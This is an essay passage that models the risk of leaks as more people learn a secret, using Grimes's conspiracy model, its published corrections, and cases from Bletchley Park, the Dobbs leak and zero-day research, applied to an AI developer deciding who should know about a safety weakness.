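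A safety finding has no such precise measure, but a summary without the steps of the attack serves a similar purpose. Still, one person may know which model has the weakness, another what kind of harm it allows, and a third that the company plans to release the model anyway. A reporter with more than two dozen sources, as Axios had in November 2026, can combine these vague accounts even if no source knows the whole story.

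## The argument that every added holder raises the risk

A secret starts to travel when one of its first holders talks, so a secret with more holders seems bound to be less safe. The argument for this rests on four premises:

1. Each holder has some chance of leaking the secret in a given period.
2. The holders' chances are independent, so a leak by one holder tells you nothing about whether another will leak.
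3. One leak is enough to do the harm.
4. Adding a holder doesn't change how the existing holders behave.

If all four are true, each new holder raises the risk by a calculable amount. If any is false, a new holder may still raise the risk, but the calculation gives the wrong amount.

### From one holder to fifty

The per-holder leak probability, *p*, is the chance that one given holder leaks within a stated period, such as a year. Her chance of staying silent is 1 − *p*. If *n* holders act independently, the chance that they all stay silent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is

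1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The marginal risk is the change in this total when one more holder joins. The chance that everyone stays silent falls from (1 − *p*)ⁿ to (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺¹, and the difference is

*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The new holder makes a difference only if she leaks and all *n* of the others would have stayed silent.

Suppose *p* is 5% a year, within the rough range of 3% to 6% that the surveys of personal secrets suggested. Ten holders then have a 40% chance of at least one leak in a year. An eleventh holder adds 3 percentage points, but a fiftieth adds only 0.4. The table gives the corresponding figures for two lower values of *p*.

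| Yearly *p* | Risk with 10 holders | Added by the 11th | Risk with 50 holders | Added by the 50th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 3.0 points | 92% | 0.4 points |
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.9 points | 39% | 0.6 points |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1 points | 4.9% | 0.1 points |

At a *p* of 0.1%, the fiftieth holder adds almost as much risk as the first, and the secret is still worth protecting. At 5%, a manager would be nearly right to think that telling one more person can't hurt when dozens already know, but only because the secret has probably already got out.

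The risk that a holder adds also depends on the order in which holders are counted. With a *p* of 5%, there is a 66% chance that at least one of the twenty-one holders in the earlier example leaks the weakness within a year. The two government officials, who heard last, add less than 4 percentage points to that. If they had heard first, they would have added almost 10, although they would be no more likely to talk. Marginal risk can therefore help a developer decide whether to tell one more person, but it is a poor way to divide blame among people who already know.

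### Estimating *p* from three scandals

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the physicist David Robert Grimes (2016) examined whether conspiracies such as a faked Moon landing could stay secret. He assumed that the people involved mostly want to keep the secret, that they leak independently, and that any leak exposes it. He counted both accidental and deliberate leaks, but not discovery by outsiders.

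His first step is the formula above. If *N* people know a secret, the chance that at least one of them leaks it in a year is

φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

He then treats φ as a rate, meaning the average number of exposures to expect per year. For rare events that happen at random and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one within *t* years is

*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*φ).

To find *p*, he needed real secrets for which he could estimate how many people knew and how long they kept quiet. He chose three scandals that insiders had exposed. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed in 2013 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting internet users' data on a vast scale through a programme called PRISM. In 1972, Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed African-American men with syphilis and withheld penicillin from them. Frederic Whitehurst revealed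 in 1998 that the FBI's forensic laboratory was using unsound tests, which had helped convict innocent people.

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. Setting *L* to one half and solving for *p* gives the lowest value consistent with that assumption.

| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
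| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

At the lowest estimate, about four people in a million leak each year. Grimes used this estimate for all his predictions because it favours the conspirators. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had known of a faked Moon landing, the chance of exposure would have passed 95% in less than four years. For the chance to stay below 5%, a five-year plot could involve at most about 2,500 people and a century-long one at most 125, according to the University of Oxford's *Too many minions spoil the plot*.

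He also concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable, but his lowest estimate doesn't support this. At that rate, a conspiracy of 1,000 people would take about 170 years to reach an even chance of exposure, compared with about three years at the FBI rate.

The choice of estimate matters just as much for an AI developer. Suppose 200 people can read a report about a dangerous weakness, and the developer needs to keep it secret for five years. The chance of a leak is about 0.4% at the low estimate and 21% at the high one. The developer might circulate the report freely if it relied on the low estimate, but withdraw it from most of its readers if it relied on the high one.

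### What the three cases leave uncertain

A secret that never came out can't appear in a sample of scandals. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares generalizing from such a sample to claiming that all toupees look fake because you have never noticed a good one. If only one in ten secrets like PRISM came out within six years, using 10% instead of 50% in Grimes's formula would lower the PRISM estimate to about a seventh of his figure. Nobody knows the real proportion, because nobody can count the secrets that people kept.

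The numbers of people are just as doubtful, but correcting them would raise *p* instead of lowering it. The PRISM estimate counts the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, but Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, thinks the number who knew may have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, *p* rises a hundredfold to 4.09 × 10⁻⁴, and PRISM goes from the lowest of the three estimates to the highest. The risk of a leak among the developer's 200 readers over five years then rises from 0.4% to about 32%.

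Grimes accepted that relying on exposed cases might make *p* look too high, but argued that his generous headcounts made his estimate more likely to be too low. That is plausible for PRISM, where the headcount could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. But he offered no way to measure the effect of the missing secrets, so he could not show which error was larger.

How long people kept each secret is also open to dispute. Grimes counted the Tuskegee study from 1947 because he thought it became unethical when doctors had an effective treatment and withheld it. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that the researchers had deceived the men from the start in 1932, and that the count should depend on how long people kept quiet, whether or not they were doing wrong. Hagen is right that an estimate of how often people leak should include every year in which they had something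 to hide. With 40 years instead of 25, the Tuskegee estimate falls to 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. For the FBI, Grimes counted from 1992, when Whitehurst was already writing to his superiors about the tests. Counting from the laboratory's foundation in 1932 would have cut that estimate to about a tenth, though Grimes reasonably doubted that anyone had known of the problems for that long.

Tuskegee was also an unusual secret, because the researchers hid the truth from their patients but published their results in medical journals, where any doctor could read them. The 25 or 40 years therefore measure how long it took for someone's objections to have an effect, and are weak evidence of how well people keep restricted information to themselves.

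Hagen quotes a different criticism from Dentith's *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, which argues that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Each had come across other people's wrongdoing, so their cases don't show how often conspirators betray a plot. Hagen answers that all three at least worked inside the institutions concerned. The objection matters little for a developer, because an employee who can read a secret file is a holder whether or not she helped to write it.

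But all three men were objecting to serious wrongdoing. People who know about a weakness in a model may have nothing to object to, in which case they might leak less often than people who know of a scandal. They could still leak by accident, for example by sending the report to the wrong address, but none of the three leaks was accidental. The scandals are a better guide to what happens when a developer hides a reckless decision, although three cases are too few even for that.

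### A mathematical error and a hidden ceiling

Three days after publication, the reader nmrqip (2016) pointed out a mathematical mistake in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. The formula for *L* works only if the number of people who know stays the same, but Grimes had also applied it to groups that shrink as their members die or disappear.

In one of his examples, 5,000 people know a secret, and their number halves every ten years. The chance that the secret has come out reaches 12% after 14 years and then falls. That chance can't fall, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. nmrqip compared the error to a medical study in which dead patients come back to life.

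Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the changing rate over time:

*L* = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(*s*) d*s*).

With the new formula, the chance in the example keeps rising until it levels off at about 30%. The error had made shrinking groups look safer than they were. The correction didn't change Grimes's main conclusions, because they assumed a constant number of people.

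In the same comment thread, Robbins argued that removing the faulty part left nothing original, only a standard probability curve and three unreliable numbers. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that applying familiar mathematics to a new subject was a contribution, and that three estimates of *p* were better than none. Richard Tol thought three observations were too few to support any conclusion. Bauch's defence is fair for a paper meant to cast doubt on a plot with 411,000 members, but a developer that must choose between 0.4% and 21% needs a much better estimate of *p*.

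The shrinking groups are of little use to a developer anyway, because an employee who resigns still knows the secret. If a five-person team replaces one member a year, ten people will know the secret after five years.

The correction left a second flaw in place. Because φ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so the chance of exposure in the first year can't exceed 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%, however many people know. At the low values of *p* that Grimes estimated, this ceiling makes almost no difference for a group of 200. But at a *p* of 5%, his formula gives the twenty-one holders a 48% chance of a leak in the first year, when the premises imply 66%. The simplest repair is to skip the rate and use 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺᵗ, which treats each year that each person knows the secret as a separate chance to leak.

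Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied the model to claims about the pandemic. He described *p* as a rate and measured it per week, but he calculated φ in the same way as before, so the 63% ceiling moved from the first year to the first week. This greatly shortens the estimates for large groups. He estimated that a plot involving 2.1 million telecoms workers would reach an even chance of exposure in about 5 weeks. His 2016 method, with the same *p* converted back to a yearly figure, gives 36 weeks, whereas a sound formula would give nearly the same answer in either unit.

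In the same paper, Grimes replied to the complaint that he counts whole workforces. He argued that a small group inside an organisation could not hide a scientific fraud, because researchers elsewhere would check the claims and would have to join the cover-up. This is a reasonable answer for COVID-19, since scientists everywhere could examine the virus's published genome. But outsiders can't test an unreleased AI model, so a developer can keep a finding about it among a few people without deceiving a whole profession.

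He also varied *p* by a factor of 100 and the number of people from 25,000 to 1 million. A secret lasted long only if both were small. This strengthens the case against very large conspiracies, but 25,000 people is far more than would normally hold one safety finding.

### Nearly 9,000 people at Bletchley Park

The best-known counterexample is Bletchley Park, the centre of British codebreaking in the Second World War. By 1945, nearly 9,000 people worked for the organisation that ran it, according to the Bletchley Park Trust. The Register's *Bletchley Park remembers 'forgotten genius' Gordon Welchman* (2015) recounts that the public knew almost nothing about their work until 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a former air force officer, published *The Ultra Secret*. Ultra was the code name for the intelligence from reading German messages. The government had somewhat relaxed its ban on mentioning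 Ultra in the spring of 1974, according to *Ultra revelations*, so the book wasn't an ordinary leak.

If all 9,000 people knew the secret for the 29 years from 1945 to 1974, they had about a 35% chance of keeping it at Grimes's lowest estimate of *p*, so their success would not be very surprising. At the FBI estimate, their chance was less than one in 100 billion, so that estimate can't have applied to all of them.

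But most of the people at Bletchley Park knew only a small part of the secret. In an account published by the Bletchley Park Trust (2022), a veteran recalled that "none of us understood the whole picture", least of all the junior staff. If 300 people knew enough to give the secret away, the FBI estimate implies a 13% chance that they would keep it for 29 years, which is low but believable. Doubt about the numbers limits what anyone can learn from Bletchley Park, just as it makes PRISM a poor guide to *p*.

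The conditions were also unusual. The veteran remembered reading the Official Secrets Act in front of a stern army captain with a gun on the table. The Register reports that couples who had met at Bletchley Park often didn't know what each other had done there, because the Act forbade them to discuss it. Some veterans still refuse to talk about their work there, according to a Google Arts & Culture exhibit. An AI developer can threaten dismissal or a lawsuit, but it can't easily recreate wartime conditions, in which almost everyone who knew the secret wanted the same side to win.

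Bletchley Park is famous partly because its staff kept quiet, so using it as evidence repeats Grimes's selection problem in reverse. The example shows that a secret with thousands of holders can last for decades, but not how often this happens. Hagen similarly argues from Tuskegee that once a secret with 6,700 holders has lasted 40 years, nobody can dismiss another of the same size and age. This goes a little too far, because one secret may have lasted by luck. Grimes's own model, at its lowest *p*, gives such a secret about a one in three chance of lasting that long.

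Ultra also had a serious leak during the war. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who worked at Bletchley Park, passed decrypted German messages to Moscow. Even so, the British public heard nothing about Ultra for another three decades.

### Holders who differ from one another

It is hard to deny that each holder has some chance of leaking, since anyone can make a mistake. But the simple formula also assumes, unrealistically, that this chance is the same for every holder and stays the same from year to year.

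If the holders differ, the chance that nobody leaks is the product of their individual chances of staying silent. With ten holders who each have a *p* of 5%, an eleventh with a *p* of 1% adds 0.6 percentage points to the risk of a leak, while one with a *p* of 20% adds 12. A developer that can tell discreet people from careless ones may therefore gain more from choosing the next holder carefully than from worrying about whether she is the eleventh or the fifteenth.

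Differences between people also change how the risk builds up over time. Suppose nine people in ten would never leak, while the tenth has a 50% chance of leaking each year. The average is still 5%, so if a developer picks ten people at random, the chance of a leak in the first year is still 40%. But over five years the chance rises to only 64%, compared with 92% if everyone had the same *p*. This is because most people who would leak do so early, and those still silent after five years are almost all people who never would.

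This gives a developer a reason to treat long-standing holders and newcomers differently. In this example, a holder who has kept quiet for five years has only about a 0.2% chance of leaking in the sixth, while a newcomer has a 5% chance. One newcomer could therefore pose more risk than an entire group that has already proved discreet.

The risk from one person can also change over time. Many of the stock tippers that Ahern studied talked on the day they learned the news. If holders of safety findings behave similarly, much of a new holder's yearly risk falls in her first few days. Taking away her access after a month would then do less good than if *p* were constant. Robbins adds that some secrets matter less as the years pass, so people may guard them less carefully. The risk could then rise again, though a leak might do less harm.

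### One grievance or one broken system

Holders in the same company can react to the same decision, and they often use the same software, so their leaks may not be independent. Assuming independence would be reasonable if people leaked only through their own carelessness.

Suppose that about once every ten years, a developer makes a decision that outrages its staff. Each holder has a 1% chance of leaking in an ordinary year and a 41% chance in the year of the bad decision. The average over many years is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of ten holders leaks in a randomly chosen year falls from 40% to 19%, because leaks are concentrated in the bad years. An eleventh holder adds 0.8 percentage points instead of 3.

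Shared grievances can therefore make the standard formula overstate the risk of adding a holder. They also make a long period without leaks less reassuring. After several ordinary years, the developer might conclude that *p* is 1% and feel safe with ten holders, but if it then announced a reckless release, about four of them would talk.

Cutting the number of holders hardly helps at that point. Having five holders instead of ten lowers the chance of a leak in a bad year only from over 99% to 93%. Reversing the decision could reduce the risk far more if it brought each holder's chance back down to 1%.

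A breach of a shared email system has a similar effect. Suppose the system has a 10% chance of a breach in a year and each of the twenty-one holders has a separate 1% chance of leaking. The total risk is about 27%. A twenty-second holder who uses the same system adds 0.7 points, because her account creates no new way for the secret to leak if a breach exposes every mailbox at once. If she works for another firm whose system has its own 10% chance of a breach, she adds almost 8 points. Most of that increase comes from her firm's system, so vetting her would do little to reduce it.

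Outsiders can also find a weakness on their own, as Zenity did at OpenAI. Grimes left out such discoveries but noted that they would make exposure more likely. They also reduce how much each extra holder adds to the total risk. If outsiders have a 50% chance of finding the weakness this year whatever the holders do, an extra holder adds only half as much risk as she would otherwise.

### When one leak is enough

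For the scandals Grimes studied, exposure meant that the public learned of the wrongdoing and accepted that it had happened, and one leak was often not enough. Hagen points out that Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the telephone company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported it and Congress took an interest, but little changed. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information before Snowden, who had documents to prove his claims. At Tuskegee, a group that included a Public Health Service employee sent an editorial condemning the study to two national newspapers, and nothing came of it.

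Because of these earlier disclosures, Grimes's *p* is closer to the chance that a person talks and convinces the public. This helps explain why it is roughly ten thousand times lower than the yearly figures from the surveys of personal secrets, which counted telling one friend as a disclosure. Robbins suggested that people gossip far more often than Grimes's estimate implies.

The premise fits dangerous technical information much better. Someone who receives a working attack method can try it whether or not the public believes it exists, and a single copy is enough. Cairncross's messages were useful to Moscow for the same reason. An embarrassing report usually needs a wider audience to do harm, and the company can deny it if the source has no documents. Test answers do harm only if they reach the model or the people who train it.

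A developer can allow for this by separating the chance that a holder leaks from the chance that the leak does harm. If each leak independently has a chance *q* of reaching someone who can misuse it, the risk of a harmful leak from *n* holders is 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ. With a *p* of 5% and a *q* of 20%, ten holders have a 10% chance of a harmful leak in a year, while their chance of any leak is still 40%. Removing the steps of the attack from most copies of a report lowers *q*, even if the developer's staff are no more discreet.

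Some secrets come out only when a second person confirms them. A newspaper may refuse to print a claim from one unnamed source but accept it from two. Suppose exposure takes leaks by at least two holders, each with a *p* of 5%. With ten holders, the chance of exposure in a year is then 9%. The second holder adds 0.25 percentage points, but the eleventh adds 1.6 and the twenty-first adds 1.9. The fiftieth still adds 1.0, more than twice what the fiftieth adds when one leak is enough.

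When one leak is enough, the first few people added to a small group raise the risk most. When a leak needs confirmation to do harm, the first few additions are fairly safe, contrary to the usual advice, and the risk grows fastest once the group is large enough that someone may already have talked. A developer that holds both an attack method and evidence of its own bad decision may therefore need different limits on how many people know each, even if the same people know both.

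Hagen accepts that a larger conspiracy is more likely to come out than a smaller one, all else being equal. But when a developer tells one more person, the existing holders may become more or less likely to leak. These calculations keep their chance of leaking the same, and neither Grimes's three scandals nor Bletchley Park can show whether that is right.

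## How a new holder changes the risk from the others

A new holder can change how likely the others are to talk, although the standard formula assumes she doesn't. She can make the others harder to catch if they talk, which gives them less reason to keep quiet. But if she fixes the problem they were tempted to talk about, telling her may make the secret safer.

### A leak with 82 suspects

On 2 May 2022 the news site Politico published a draft of the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the case that ended the constitutional right to abortion. The draft had circulated inside the Court since 10 February. The Court's Marshal, who oversees its security, led an inquiry. In her report, released with the Court's *Statement of the Court Concerning the Leak Investigation* (2023), she found that 82 employees had access to the draft, in addition to the nine justices.

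Her team interviewed 97 employees, and all of them denied disclosing the draft and signed sworn statements. The investigators collected the Court's laptops and phones, read call records, and checked whether anyone had researched whether leaking was legal. They still could not show that any particular person was more likely than not to be the source.

The Marshal concluded that too many people had access to sensitive documents, but she also blamed poor records. At least 34 employees had printed the draft, many of them more than once. The printers' logs showed very few of these printouts because many printers were not on the Court's network and typically logged only the last 60 documents. With complete records, the investigators might have narrowed 82 suspects to a handful. A leaker's protection therefore depends on how many holders investigators can't rule out, which may be far fewer than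 the total.

The Marshal also couldn't rule out an accident, such as someone leaving a copy in a public place. Some employees admitted telling a spouse or partner about the draft and the vote, and some thought the rules allowed them to discuss confidential work at home. People who don't think they are doing anything wrong have no reason to care how many other suspects there are. The inquiry shows that a source can go unidentified among 82 suspects, but it doesn't show that the size of the group encouraged the leak.

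Pozen (2013) offers evidence from more cases in *The Leaky Leviathan*, a legal study of leaks from the US government. He accepts that leaks about a secret programme are harder to trace when many people know about it. A former Defense Department official told him that leaks are also easier to trace when few people know. When a journalist's book describes a meeting that only a few people attended, the official said, it is often clear who could have talked.

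From 2005 to 2009, intelligence agencies reported an average of 37 leaks a year to the Justice Department, or about 185 in total. The FBI investigated 26 of them and identified suspects in 14, or roughly 8% of all the reported leaks. The size of the group was only one obstacle, because the FBI had also abandoned numerous investigations when the reporting agency failed to cooperate.

### When suspects multiply

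An invented example shows how much the loss of deterrence could matter. Suppose a sole holder has a 0.2% chance of leaking in a year, because everyone would know that she did it. As the number of suspects, *n*, grows, each holder's chance rises towards 2%:

*p* = 0.2% + 1.8% × (1 − 1/*n*).

The fraction 1/*n* is the chance that an investigator with no evidence would pick the right person. The table assumes that every holder is a suspect.

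| Holders | Each holder's yearly chance | Total risk | Total if each had stayed at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 7.9% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 17% | 2.0% |
| 82 | 2.0% | 81% | 15% |

Adding a second holder raises the total risk of a leak from 0.2% to 2.2%. Nearly half of that increase comes from the first holder, who is now more likely to leak because suspicion would fall on two people instead of one.

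This effect is almost gone by the tenth holder, who raises each of the others' chance of leaking only from 1.80% to 1.82%. Concern about deterrence is therefore a good reason for a developer to limit a secret to one or two people, but a poor reason to refuse to add an 83rd.

Real holders may not follow this curve. Some might feel safe only among fifty suspects, and others might never think about getting caught. The formula also doesn't apply to accidents, since a person who sends a report to the wrong address hasn't considered her chances of escaping blame.

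### Marked copies and software that looks for leakers

Being one of many holders may not hide a leaker if investigators can tell the holders apart. One method is to give each recipient a slightly different copy, with a changed word or an extra space, so the owner can see whose copy appeared in the press. If ten holders expect the owner to trace a leak, each one's chance of leaking may stay at 0.2%, which would make the total risk 2% instead of 17%.

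A unique mark on each copy might have helped in the *Dobbs* inquiry, because Politico published an image of the draft itself. Experts compared the image with samples from the Court's printers and copiers and found nothing useful. But a mark would have shown only whose copy it was, and the Marshal noted that the source could have been someone with access to an employee's home.

Holders and reporters can also get around the marks. Two holders who compare their copies can find the differences, and a careful reporter can describe a document without printing it. Marks also don't help when someone passes on a secret by word of mouth.

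Michael Chertoff, a former homeland security secretary and the US Supreme Court's outside adviser, recommended two measures to prevent leaks. His statement accompanying the Court's *Marshal's Report of Findings & Recommendations* (2023) proposed limiting printed and emailed copies, and using software to control how people use, edit and share documents. Such software can deter leakers by recording who did what, and can also prevent people from forwarding files by mistake.

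OpenAI's security team reportedly looks for leakers by giving published news articles to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. ChatGPT then suggests files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. The source is The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which summarises a report by The Information based on one person's account. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

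A list of people with access only identifies suspects. In the earlier example, 103 people could look up the finding about the unreleased model. If the software picked out five who had opened the report shortly before a story appeared, and one person had leaked it, at least four of the five would be innocent. The leaker might not be among them, because a director could have heard about the weakness in a meeting without ever opening the report. An intruder could also use the software to search the whole company's secrets, which makes it a tempting target.

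A hunt for a leaker can change how innocent people behave. ABA Journal's *SCOTUS justices were questioned but not implicated in Dobbs leak probe*, citing The New York Times, reports that some Supreme Court employees feared that stray comments about justices or cases could be damaging even if unrelated to the leak. Some consulted lawyers after the Court asked for their personal phones. Employees at an AI developer who expect the security team to read their messages may stop writing down doubts about a model, or may switch to an app that deletes messages. The developer would then know less about its own risks and have fewer records to search after a leak.

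Resentment could also cancel part of the gain from tracing. If marked copies kept the risk from each of ten holders at 0.2%, but resentment of the surveillance added one percentage point to each, the total risk would be about 11%, still below the 17% without tracing. The gain would disappear if resentment added about 1.6 points per holder.

Marked copies probably cause less resentment than software that scans everyone's email, because they affect only people who receive a sensitive document. They also don't require monitoring other conversations, including an employee's messages to a regulator, which the law may protect.

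### Why governments tolerate leaks

Tracing deters people only if they expect the owner to act on the results. By Pozen's count, the US government had brought roughly a dozen criminal cases over leaks to the media in its history by 2013, eight of them under President Obama. Officials usually say the number is low because leakers are hard to find and hard to try without revealing more secrets. Pozen argues that leaders also tolerate leaks because they benefit from them.

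One benefit is cover for leaks that leaders arrange themselves, which Pozen calls plants. For example, unnamed officials told reporters about American drone strikes in Yemen while the programme was still classified. If the White House approved those conversations, it could defend the strikes without officially admitting to them. This works best when readers can't tell whether the White House arranged a story. If the government caught every unauthorised leaker, readers would conclude that the remaining anonymous stories were official.

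Leaks can also make a secretive government easier to trust. If people expect abuses to leak, they have some reason to believe officials will avoid committing them, and may accept more secrecy. Pozen adds that officials use leaks to get the attention of a president they can't reach directly. He also says that many disclosures fall between authorised and unauthorised, so a strict investigation could embarrass the people who ordered it.

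President Reagan went further than any other president in trying to stop leaks. His administration planned to use lie detector tests more and to require officials to give notice before speaking to reporters. Journalists protested, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that nobody in his department would take a lie detector test, and the crackdown ended after three weeks. Pozen accepts that administrations may retreat like this more because they fear mistrust and low morale than because they consciously like leaks.

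Sagar (2013), a political scientist, replied that Pozen's account underestimates the obstacles. He argues that the government has been unable as well as unwilling to stop leaks, because of legal and technological limits and political pressure on elected leaders. The FBI's record fits both views, since it often found a suspect when it investigated, but finding one did not guarantee a conviction.

By Pozen's argument, some new holders add more risk than the chance that they will leak themselves. He reports that leaks come mostly from senior officials with good media contacts, whom governments rarely punish. If a developer tells a director who briefs reporters whenever it suits him, and does nothing about the briefings, its engineers may decide that the rules aren't serious. Each engineer then becomes more likely to talk, even though telling the director didn't make their leaks any harder to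 trace.

A company might tolerate some leaks for the same reason Pozen says governments do. Outsiders may believe its safety claims more readily if they expect employees to reveal serious failures. That reasoning applies to leaking evidence of a reckless decision but not the steps of an attack, since the public can learn that a weakness exists without learning how to exploit it.

### People who add little or no risk

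Briefing someone who already knows a secret gives her nothing new to leak. It may even make her more discreet, because she learns that the information is restricted. The Court employees who thought they could discuss confidential work with their spouses might have kept quiet if someone had explained the rule.

Briefing a person who has only heard a rumour turns her into a source a reporter can rely on. Governments treat official confirmation as a separate secret for a similar reason. Pozen quotes a US court's view that foreign governments can often ignore an unofficial disclosure, but can less easily ignore an official one. A developer that briefs its staff to calm a rumour may therefore give them something more valuable to leak.

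Telling someone a secret they would soon learn anyway mainly adds the risk that they leak it before they would have learned it. If each holder has a 5% chance of leaking in a year, telling an engineer one month early adds at most about 0.4 percentage points. If she is most likely to talk in her first few days, as many stock tippers did, telling her early adds even less to the chance that she ever leaks. But it could cause her to leak before the repair rather than after it, which would do more harm.

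A person who receives only a harmless part of a finding also adds little, unless someone can combine it with other parts.

An owner can sometimes worry less about a leak when the secret is about to expire. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examines more than 200 zero-day exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws with no public fix. Writing a working exploit after finding the flaw took a median of 22 days, although almost a third took a week or less. An outsider who learns of a flaw two days before it is fixed will therefore often be too late to exploit it. These exploits date from 2002 to 2016, and AI agents that write exploits may have since shortened the time needed.

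Other secrets stay valuable until they become public. The *Dobbs* draft leaked less than two months before the Court published its final ruling in June 2022. The justices still called the leak one of the worst breaches of trust in the Court's history, because it exposed their deliberations before they had finished. News of a takeover is likewise worth a lot to a trader until the announcement makes it worthless.

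### Flaws that someone else may find

People sometimes justify telling one more person by saying that outsiders will find the weakness anyway. Governments that keep software flaws secret for spying also have to consider whether an adversary might discover them. Ablon and Bogart, who worked at the research organisation RAND, tried to measure how often this happens. They obtained data on exploits from a private group of researchers and checked how many of the underlying flaws others had since found and made public.

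Others found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in a typical 90-day period, about 5.7% over a year, and 40% over the full 14 years. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years before the flaws became publicly known.

A 5.7% yearly chance of rediscovery is a weak reason to tell more people. With a *p* of 5%, an eleventh holder adds 3.0 percentage points to the risk of a leak if outsiders have no chance of finding the weakness on their own, and 2.8 points if they have a 5.7% chance.

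That average may be too reassuring for a newly discovered flaw. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about a year and a half, and those that others found often stopped working within the first year. Ablon and Bogart looked for features, such as the type of software, that would predict which flaws last, but none was statistically significant. A developer therefore can't assume that its own weakness will last.

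Exploits that the group bought from outside sellers lasted only 1.4 years on average. Each had at least one extra holder, the seller, who might have told someone else about it or sold it to them. But sellers may also have offered flaws that were easier to find, so the extra holder may not be the reason for the shorter life.

Other people doubt the RAND figures more generally. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset is small and may be unusual. The RAND study also counted flaws that became public, while critics of government secrecy worry most about adversaries who find a flaw and tell nobody. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, a seller of zero-days said they last closer to one year on average, and three at most. His estimate was an impression from his own trade rather than a systematic count, but he may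 have seen newer flaws than most of those in RAND's dataset, which goes back to 2002.

Weaknesses in AI models may also be easier to rediscover than the software flaws in the RAND study. Millions of people can try different requests on a public chatbot, and AI agents can now search for software flaws themselves. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model, so its weaknesses are harder for them to find. For such a model, the release date may matter more than any yearly rate of rediscovery.

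Outsiders may find the weakness on their own, which is a stronger argument for telling someone who can repair it, because a repair protects users from those outsiders as well as from leaks, while silence protects them only from leaks.

### Holders who make a secret safer

Suppose ten people know about a weakness that will take a year to repair, and each has a 5% chance of leaking it in that time. The chance of a leak before the repair is 40%. If an engineer who is as likely to leak as the others joins them and finishes the repair in three months, that chance falls to 13%.

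She doesn't need to be nearly that fast to be worth telling. If the risk is constant over time, telling her lowers the total risk as long as she shortens the work by more than one eleventh, or 33 days out of a year. But if people mostly leak in their first few days, shortening the work helps less, because the original ten have already passed their riskiest period.

A security engineer can lower the risk of a leak even if the repair takes just as long. In the earlier example, the developer could cut the number of people who can look up the report from 103 to 50 by moving it to a smaller folder. An engineer who suggests this adds one holder and removes 53. She may also make a breach of the email system less likely. With twenty-one holders at 1% each and a 10% chance of a breach, the total risk was about 27%. If she adds her own 1% chance of leaking but halves the chance of a breach to 5%, the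 total falls to about 24%.

Other new holders lower the risk by removing a reason for existing holders to leak. An ombudsman, who hears complaints independently of the managers involved, can take a worried tester's objection to the board. Suppose twenty holders each have a 5% chance of leaking in a year, so the chance that at least one leaks is 64%. The developer then tells an ombudsman, who has a 1% chance of leaking. If the twenty trust her enough that each one's chance falls to 2%, the total risk drops to 34%. If their chances stay at 5%, it rises to just under 65%.

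### The break-even condition

The same comparison works for any new holder. Let *p* be the chance that each of *n* existing holders leaks before she joins, *p*′ their chance afterwards, and *r* her own chance. If everyone's decision is independent, telling her lowers the total risk when

(1 − *r*)(1 − *p*′)ⁿ > (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The left side is the chance that everyone stays silent with her in the group, and the right side is the chance without her. When the chances are small, the condition is close to

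*r* < *n*(*p* − *p*′).

Her own risk has to be smaller than the combined fall in everyone else's.

Suppose an ombudsman has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, and each person who already holds it has a 5% chance. If there are twenty holders, she would have to lower each one's chance to 4.95% to justify telling her. If there are only two, she would have to lower each one's chance to about 4.5%. Large groups therefore have the most to gain from a holder who reduces everyone's risk, although the owners of widely held secrets are also the most reluctant to add anyone.

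The condition also shows when help can backfire. If the developer adds an investigator with a 1% chance of leaking, and his questions anger twenty holders enough to raise each one's chance of leaking from 5% to 6%, the total risk rises from 64% to 71%.

A developer should apply the condition separately to secrets that could do different kinds of harm. An ombudsman may keep an angry tester from exposing a reckless decision but do nothing to stop a careless tester from emailing the attack method to the wrong person. Giving the ombudsman the method too would make it more likely to leak. She can usually judge a complaint about a release from a description of the danger, without the steps of the attack.

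### Whether complaints channels prevent leaks

We can't calculate whether an ombudsman would lower *p* from 5% to 2%, or at all, because that depends on how people behave. Pozen notes that none of the officials whom the Obama administration charged with leaking to the media had used the whistleblowing process that the law provides. This could be because the process satisfied the people who used it, so they never went to the press, or because people with serious complaints thought it was useless or dangerous. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would also need to know how many officials used the process and how many of those later leaked.

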